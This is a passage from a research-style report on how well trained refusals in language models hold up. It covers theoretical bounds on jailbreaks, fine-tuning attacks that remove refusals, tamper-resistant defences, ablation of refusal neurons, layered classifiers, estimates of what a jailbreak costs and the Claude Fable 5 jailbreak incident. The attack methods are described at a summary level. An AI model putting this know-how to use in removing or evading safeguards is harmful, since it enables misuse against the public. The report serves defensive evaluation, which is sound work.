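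By the same calculation, generating 100 answers and choosing the best-behaved one adds only ln(100)/β, or about half a sentence, to the prompt an attacker needs. A conversation is harder for the attacker, since the model's own good answers become part of the context and favour P₊. In the experiments, β was about five times higher for the RLHF model than for the pretrained one. RLHF might therefore make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt, though Wolf and colleagues leave this as a conjecture.

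Besides a small chance of harmful text, the proof requires that the bad source stay bad after every prompt and remain distinguishable from the good one however long the text becomes. Real models may not split into two such sources. Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract the two sources from a model, so they used fine-tuned copies as stand-ins and measured traits such as agreeableness instead of help with dangerous requests.

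Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as a harmful task, and a query, the wording around it. The attacker may change only the query. For each concept there are many possible harmful answers and safe answers, and a jailbreak succeeds if the total probability of the harmful ones reaches a threshold p. If the attacker can move the model's output distribution by up to ε towards the harmful region, the chance that a jailbreak exists is at least

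1 − γ_s × (1 − Φ(a + √(n − 1) × ε))

Here ε is a distance, unlike in Wolf and colleagues' formula. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, n is the number of possible answers, and the value of a rises with the share of those answers that are harmful. γ_s reflects how strongly training has concentrated models in the very safe region. The bound approaches 1 as ε or the share of harmful answers grows, but if training makes γ_s large enough, the bound falls below zero and is uninformative. The argument also assumes that harmful answers remain possible after safety training and that a prompt's wording can shift the output by ε, so it assumes much of what it is meant to explain.

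Neither theorem shows how hard an attack is to carry out. Even a short prompt can be very hard to find. Wolf and colleagues built their prompts by sampling from a model fine-tuned to behave badly, which is simple with access to the weights but not through a chat window. Su and colleagues suggest that ε might correspond to the amount of computing available to an attacker, but don't explain how to convert one into the other. Their threshold p can also be very low. At p = 0.001, an attacker would need about 1,000 samples on average to get one harmful answer, and a provider could detect or block many of those attempts. The theorems cover only the model, not the filters or account bans around it. They also don't establish that a harmful answer obtained through a jailbreak would be accurate enough to help anyone cause harm.

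*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) studies a different limit, the best result any training method can achieve with a given reward and base model. It doesn't settle whether some prompt can undo that result.

#### E-RLHF

Su and colleagues used their analysis to change RLHF. The usual KL penalty keeps the new model close to the reference model's answers, including its harmful answers to harmful prompts. This is the same conflict that Wei and colleagues identified. E-RLHF gives the reference model a safer version of each harmful prompt, x_s, and leaves the prompt to the model in training unchanged:

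minimise −E[r(x, y)] + β × KL(π_θ(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x_s))

r and β have their usual RLHF meanings. The penalty now pulls the model towards safe answers. The experiments used a DPO version of the method, and x_s was the harmful prompt with a safety reminder in front.

The new version brought modest gains over ordinary DPO. It lowered the average ASR from 42.0% to 37.0% across 11 tests on HarmBench requests, including plain ones, and from 28.4% to 20.9% on 100 requests from another benchmark. Its MT-Bench score was slightly lower, at 6.6 instead of 6.8. Adding the reminder to harmless prompts as well made the model less safe, so the method depends on labelling prompts correctly. The penalty was only part of the problem, since 23.5% of plain HarmBench requests still succeeded.

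### How far refusal training generalises

The claim that defences in the weights generalise better covers four kinds of unfamiliar material, and the evidence differs for each.

Refusal training carries over best to new harmful subjects. Xu and colleagues' fine-tuning on HarmBench worked almost as well on other requests, but the circuit-breaker experiments showed less transfer between distant categories of harm. A developer can reasonably expect examples about several kinds of fraud to help with another kind, but can't rely on them for requests about weapons.

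Results for new wording, languages and formats are less consistent. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, even rephrasing questions as instructions weakened the protection, and the multiple-choice result suggests that more recent models still have such gaps. Adding training examples that cover a gap usually closes it, and training a model to reason about the rules may close others. Developers still have to test each format separately, since success in one is only weak evidence of success in another.

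How well trained refusals stop new methods of attack depends on whether the attacker adapts. Decoupled refusal training used no jailbreaks, yet it reduced CodeAttack's success rate by three-quarters. Circuit breakers and training on internal disturbances also stopped many attacks absent from their training data. This generalisation helps against people who copy published jailbreaks, but an attacker trained specifically against circuit breakers eventually succeeded on every request. There is also no good evidence that these methods generally work better than prompt-level defences, since circuit breakers beat a safety reminder on only one of the two models in Xu and colleagues' comparison.

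The evidence is weakest for long conversations and agents. Self-play and circuit breakers both left models open to many multi-turn attacks. Circuit breakers did reduce harmful tool use by an agent, so some protection carries over, but the agents that Mia and colleagues tested could act unsafely before giving a harmless final answer. Many other agent tests involve hidden instructions or misconduct by the agent itself, so they provide only indirect evidence about refusals. Adding tool descriptions and varied system prompts to the training data, as Anthropic did, might strengthen refusals. To find out, a developer would need to give an agent harmful tasks from users and check every action as well as the final answer.

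## Releasing the weights or serving the model behind other safeguards

How far a developer can rely on trained refusals depends on who controls the weights after release. Anyone who downloads a published model can train it further, and the developer can't recall the copy. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can put filters around the model, watch for misuse and change its safeguards when someone finds a weakness. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which falls between the two cases.

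### When other people can retrain the model

Research in 2023 showed that a small amount of further training, sometimes on just 100 harmful examples, could undo refusals. The same year, Qi, Zeng and colleagues found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals too. A company that adapts a model to answer questions about its products could therefore make it less safe without noticing.

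Accidental damage is much easier to deal with, because the person doing the fine-tuning wants the refusals to survive. They can rerun a safety test afterwards and add refusals to the training data. In *Safety at One Shot*, a single well-chosen refusal repaired some models. These fixes don't help against someone who removes the refusals on purpose.

Keeping the weights private doesn't solve the problem if customers can fine-tune the model. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, the nonprofit FAR.AI reports that combining jailbreaks with fine-tuning removes safeguards more effectively than fine-tuning on harmful data alone, and that this works on both proprietary and open-weight models. The provider still has some defences that an open-weight developer lacks. It can inspect the customer's data, test the resulting model before serving it, and keep its filters running. It can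 also change how the model is trained. For instance, a defence called Antibody makes some of the customer's examples count more than others during fine-tuning, which the provider can't do once the customer has a private copy.

### Training meant to survive fine-tuning

Several research groups have tried to make refusals hard to remove even for someone who has the weights. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys 15 such defences. An attacker needs a model that is both harmful and capable, and the paper sorts the defences by which of these they try to prevent. Some try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, while others let it learn but try to make it lose its general abilities in the process.

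Representation noising (RepNoise), which Rosati, Wehner and colleagues published in 2024, belongs to the first group. It aims to destroy the internal information that harmful fine-tuning would build on. Zloczower and colleagues write the general form of such a defence as

L(θ) = L_align(θ) − β L_h(θ) + α R_purge(θ)

L_align is the ordinary loss for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. L_h is the loss on harmful answers, and subtracting it trains the model to give those answers a low probability. R_purge penalises useful structure in the model's activations on harmful text, and β and α set the strength of the two additions to L_align. In RepNoise, R_purge measures how far those activations are from random noise at each layer. If the activations carry no usable information, an attacker's gradient updates should do little to restore harmful answers.

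Tamper-resistant training (TAR), by Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), rehearses the attack instead. At each stage the program fine-tunes a copy of the model as an attacker would, for a set number of steps K, and then adjusts the original weights so that the attacked copy behaves better:

L(θ) = L_align(θ) + λ R(θ′)

Here θ′ is the weights after the simulated attack, R penalises bad behaviour at θ′, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. One version of TAR trains the attacked model to keep preferring refusals, and another keeps its predictions on harmful text as uncertain as possible. TAR applies the penalty at several points along the simulated attack.

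Both defences did well in their original evaluations. In 2025 Qi, Wei and colleagues tested them again and found that the conclusions could be overturned by small changes to the attack, such as a different random seed, training program, learning-rate schedule, prompt format or dataset. The seed is the most telling change because it controls only chance details of a training run. If a defence fails under some seeds, an attacker can beat it by rerunning the same attack with new ones.

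### What happens when the attacker trains for longer

Zloczower and colleagues argue that even if a defence stops the attack it was designed for, it probably won't hold if the attacker keeps going. Each of the 15 defences protects against an attacker who stays within certain limits, and nothing enforces those limits after release.

| Type of defence | What the training does | Examples | What the protection covers |
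|---|---|---|---|
| Robust region | Preserves refusals under small changes to the weights or activations | Vaccine, VAA | Changes up to a chosen size |
| Information removal | Makes activations on harmful text uninformative | RepNoise | The representations the model had when it was defended |
| Look-ahead | Trains against a simulated attack | TAR, Booster, CTRAP | Attacks about as long as the simulated one |
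| Coupling | Makes learning harmful answers damage ordinary skills | SEAM, SDD | The link between the two that training created |

A defence of the first type might place the model on a nearly flat stretch of the harmful loss, where each training step achieves little. If each step makes only a tenth of the usual progress, the attacker can take ten times as many. The weights may eventually leave the flat stretch, after which progress speeds up. The researchers present this as one possible mechanism and don't claim it explains every defence. The developer can't respond by training for longer, because the attacker decides how many steps to take after seeing the finished weights.

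To test the prediction, they applied six of the defences to each of four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They then attacked every defended model, and an undefended copy, by fine-tuning it on the same 9,000 harmful questions and answers. They ran each attack for three passes through the data at each of three learning rates, which gave 72 runs on defended models. At 21 points in each run, an automated judge scored the model's answers to 1,000 new harmful prompts on how useful they were to the person asking, from 0 to 1. A set of 600 multiple-choice questions measured general ability.

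All 72 defended models were more harmful at the end than at the start, by an average of 0.372. On Llama 3.1 8B, at the highest learning rate, the six defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527 after three passes through the data, and the undefended one scored 0.528.

The results were less uniform than the count of 72 out of 72 suggests, because the smallest increase was only 0.022. These runs at the highest learning rate show the range.

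| Model and defence | Harmfulness | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat, Vaccine | 0.013 → 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| Zephyr 7B, CTRAP | 0.028 → 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| Qwen3 8B, VAA | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 → 0.255 |
| Zephyr 7B, VAA | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

The attack on the Llama 2 model succeeded completely, making the model both harmful and more capable. The Qwen3 model ended up scoring close to chance on the multiple-choice questions, so the attacker gained little from it. VAA withstood the attack on Zephyr, but the defence itself had already lowered the model's general ability score from 0.664 to 0.425, and few developers would release a model that had lost so much.

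In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over about the same amount of training as in the undefended model. Attackers often didn't have to train past the point the defences were designed for, although the paper's title suggests they have to go a little further.

The study didn't test TAR or any defence based on removing information, such as RepNoise. Each run used a single random seed, and the researchers had to adapt one defence from its original purpose of making a model forget dangerous biology. They also chose the settings for four of the defences partly with the same 600 questions they later used to measure ability. But most of the attack's limitations favour the defences. The attack used one dataset and a fixed recipe that wasn't designed to exploit any particular defence, so a skilled attacker would probably do better.

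### Attacks that need no training

Someone with the weights may not have to train the model to stop it refusing. They can remove the refusal direction, or switch off the neurons that refusals depend on most. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko say there are only a few thousand of these neurons, and cite studies in which switching them off hardly affected general ability. An attacker who does this may avoid the loss of skills that some fine-tuning attacks cause.

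Their repair, which spreads refusal across more of the network, also held up against a second method, not used in training, for finding the important neurons. This is encouraging, because a defence could easily have moved refusal to neurons that one search method misses. But this result doesn't address fine-tuning attacks.

On present evidence, the developer of an open-weight model should expect someone to produce a version that doesn't refuse. Refusal training still prevents casual and accidental misuse, since many people will use the model as released. But the developer should decide whether to release the weights based on what the model could do for a malicious user without its refusals. The developer can find this out by testing a non-refusing version internally before release.

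### Refusals as one layer of a hosted service

A company that serves its own model can accept that the model sometimes fails to refuse, if other safeguards catch those failures. In 2025, starting with Claude Opus 4, Anthropic deployed Constitutional Classifiers, which are separate models that screen for harmful content. Two months later, OpenAI introduced a layered system of safeguards with ChatGPT Agent.

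OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the layers of safeguards for a current model. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, including through adversarial training against jailbreaks. In higher-risk uses, classifiers that monitor the model's internal activations as it writes can pause the answer until a second check determines whether the content is harmful. A fast classifier also detects conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and passes them to a slower reasoning model, which can block the answer. The company also reviews suspicious accounts and can restrict or ban them.

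Several layers help most when they fail on different attacks. Suppose refusals and a classifier each stop 90% of jailbreak attempts. If their failures are independent, 1% of attempts get past both, but if the same disguises defeat both, as many as 10% could, in which case the classifier would add nothing. OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make shared failures less likely.

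For the system card, OpenAI tested the model with and without the other safeguards. The table gives the share of jailbreak attempts each model refused with no classifiers running.

| Subject of the request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
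| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

The comparison exaggerates the improvement, because attacker models wrote these prompts to defeat OpenAI's earlier models. GPT-5.6 Sol would refuse far more than 5.8% of the harmful requests it receives in practice. Still, the results for GPT-6 Astra are good evidence that refusal training can generalise to another attacker. Half the prompts in each row came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data. OpenAI doesn't report results for that half separately, but even if it contained all of Astra's failures, Astra would still have refused 94.6% of the unfamiliar high-risk biology prompts and 83% of the unfamiliar cybersecurity prompts. OpenAI also reports better results against attackers that adapt over several turns.

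A model that refuses 91.5% of attacks still needs other protection, because at least one of ten attacks would succeed about 59% of the time if the attempts were independent. Some of the gains also came with more refusals of harmless requests. OpenAI notes that the smaller GPT-6 Luna may score well partly because it refuses more in general. On a separate test of harmless biology requests, Astra answered 97.8%, compared with 98.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

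Tests of the complete system gave different results. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. The classifiers' contribution can't be calculated by comparing these numbers with those in the table, because the prompts differ and SecureBio's criteria for refusal may not match OpenAI's policy.

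OpenAI also attacked the whole system before launch. One part of its automated testing used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, and the attackers could see the model's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies. They found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits, and OpenAI then worked to block those jailbreaks. Four outside companies found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak. Even so, OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any such model, and says it aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find.

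Hosting also lets a company give different users different safeguards. Anthropic released one model as both Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different levels of protection in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's access programme for vetted security workers raised Astra's completion rate on one kind of exploit task from 2.4% to 92%. A developer who publishes weights has to choose one level of protection for everyone, which users can then lower.

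### What it costs to find a jailbreak

In July 2026, FAR.AI compared four hosted models by how much an attacker would have to spend to break them (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The team combined 67 known techniques into 1,000 random attacks, and an experienced red-teamer designed another 500. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

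The team found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It found one for every $58 it spent on random attacks against SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, and one for every $278 against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each figure is the total spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found.

Ten slight variations on one idea don't amount to ten separate weaknesses, so the researchers also made a more careful estimate. They imagine an attacker who tries each candidate on eight requests, drops it if it succeeds on fewer than half, and tests the survivors on 103 requests in total to confirm that they are reliable. In plain notation, the expected cost is

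cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N/W) × D

where c is the price of one attempt, s the share of candidates that survive the first test, N the number of candidates, and W the number expected to pass both tests. D is at least 1 and rises if the successful attacks are near-duplicates. With invented numbers, suppose each attempt costs $0.05, 5% of 1,000 candidates survive the first test, 10 should pass both, and D is 2. Testing a candidate takes 12.75 attempts on average, and the attacker goes through about 100 candidates. That comes to about $64, which the correction for duplicates doubles to $128.

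A universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs between $102 and $206 by this method in the four domains where the team found any, and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro costs between $307 and $581. The models rank in the same order as before. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates the result by describing a $58 attack on Grok 4.5 that works in every domain tested. According to the technical report, the team found no universal jailbreak for that model in biology.

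When a search finds nothing, the formula would divide by zero, so the researchers set W to about 3, the largest expected number of successes that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing none. The resulting estimate is that an attacker would need to spend at least $14,200, if a universal jailbreak exists at all. The same figure appears for every model and domain where the random search found nothing, including Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on biology. It therefore seems to reflect how much FAR.AI searched more than how strong each model is, and a larger search with no successes would have produced a larger number.

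The estimate also applies only to static attacks by an attacker who already had FAR.AI's tools. An attacker who adapts might succeed where these failed. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 either, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that experts at the UK's AI Security Institute found one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. The two teams may have tested different versions of the safeguards. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that, of two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort to break as the other, and that the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

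#### Why the result can't be credited to refusal training

FAR.AI attacked complete services, so it measured refusals and filters together. Its tests of harmful requests without jailbreaks give some idea of how much the filters contributed. The team sent each of 360 requests ten times and recorded how often the service rejected a request before the model began to answer.

| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
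|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology requests blocked before the model answered | 100% | 81–100% | 97–100% | 81–83% |
| Requests in other domains blocked before the model answered | 100% | 0–94% | 0–3% | 0–39% |
| Plain requests answered at least once in ten tries | 0 of 360 | 1 of 360 | 1 of 360 | 15 of 360 |
| Universal jailbreaks, random search | 0 | 0 | 18 | 63 |
| Universal jailbreaks, expert design | 0 | 0 | 231 | 385 |

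(The ranges cover different sets of requests and, in the second row, different domains.)

No plain request reached Claude Fable 5, so these results don't measure how well the model itself would have refused them. Biology is the domain where all four services blocked most requests in advance and where random search found no universal jailbreak for any of them. This suggests that filters accounted for much of the difference, though four models are too few to prove it.

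Gemini 3.1 Pro is the clearest example of how testing only plain requests can lead a developer to overrate a model's refusals. In the four domains outside biology, almost nothing was blocked before it reached the model, and Gemini declined nearly every plain request. Yet the team found universal jailbreaks for it in all four domains for a few hundred dollars.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the opposite combination. In OpenAI's later tests, the model alone refused only 5.8% of the high-risk biology jailbreaks, but FAR.AI couldn't find a universal jailbreak for the service. The two teams used different attacks, so this isn't a controlled comparison. *Path to Astra* (2026) says OpenAI concentrated on the system around the model for GPT-5.6 and put more work into the model's own refusals for Astra. In chemistry, where the service blocked almost no plain requests in advance, the model's refusals may have provided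 much more of the protection.

### The restriction of Claude Fable 5

A single jailbreak can now have consequences well beyond one harmful answer. According to SecurityWeek, an outside bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 before Anthropic released it on June 9, 2026. Three days after the release, the US government barred non-US citizens from using the model. Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* says the reported cause was Amazon's discovery of a jailbreak that let the model search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic couldn't separate users by citizenship, so it suspended access for everyone.

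Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it gave no more help than other public models. The government lifted the restriction on June 30, and the model returned the next day. The security company F5 reports that Anthropic added a new classifier, which sends suspicious requests to an older model. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of tests but also flags some legitimate coding. Anthropic could add this protection within weeks because it still controlled the service. If it had published the weights, releasing a corrected version would not have changed the copies people already had.

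### What to record before relying on refusals

A developer who intends to count trained refusals as a safeguard should be able to show other people what evidence supports that decision. The record should include:

- The exact version tested, with its system prompt and reasoning settings, and a list of every filter that was running. A later change to any of these can make the results out of date.
- Who will be able to change the weights. This includes customers with access to fine-tuning, and the developer should also state how it protects the weights from theft.
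- How often the model alone refuses plain requests, known jailbreaks and attacks that adapt to it. Each result needs the number of attempts and the access the attacker had, and results for attackers that supplied training data belong in a separate column.
- The same attacks on the complete service, with a note of which layer stopped each one. Without this, nobody can tell whether the layers cover for one another or fail together.
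- The rate of needless refusals for the model alone and for the complete service.
- For open weights or customer fine-tuning, harmfulness and general ability at several points during a fine-tuning attack. The developer should continue well past the budget the defence was designed for, use several random seeds, and attack an undefended copy in the same way for comparison.
- What the model can do to help with serious harm when it doesn't refuse. If the answer is unacceptable and other people will hold the weights, better refusal scores shouldn't change the decision.
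- The result that would lead the developer to restrict or withdraw a hosted model, the person who can order it, and how quickly a fix could reach users.
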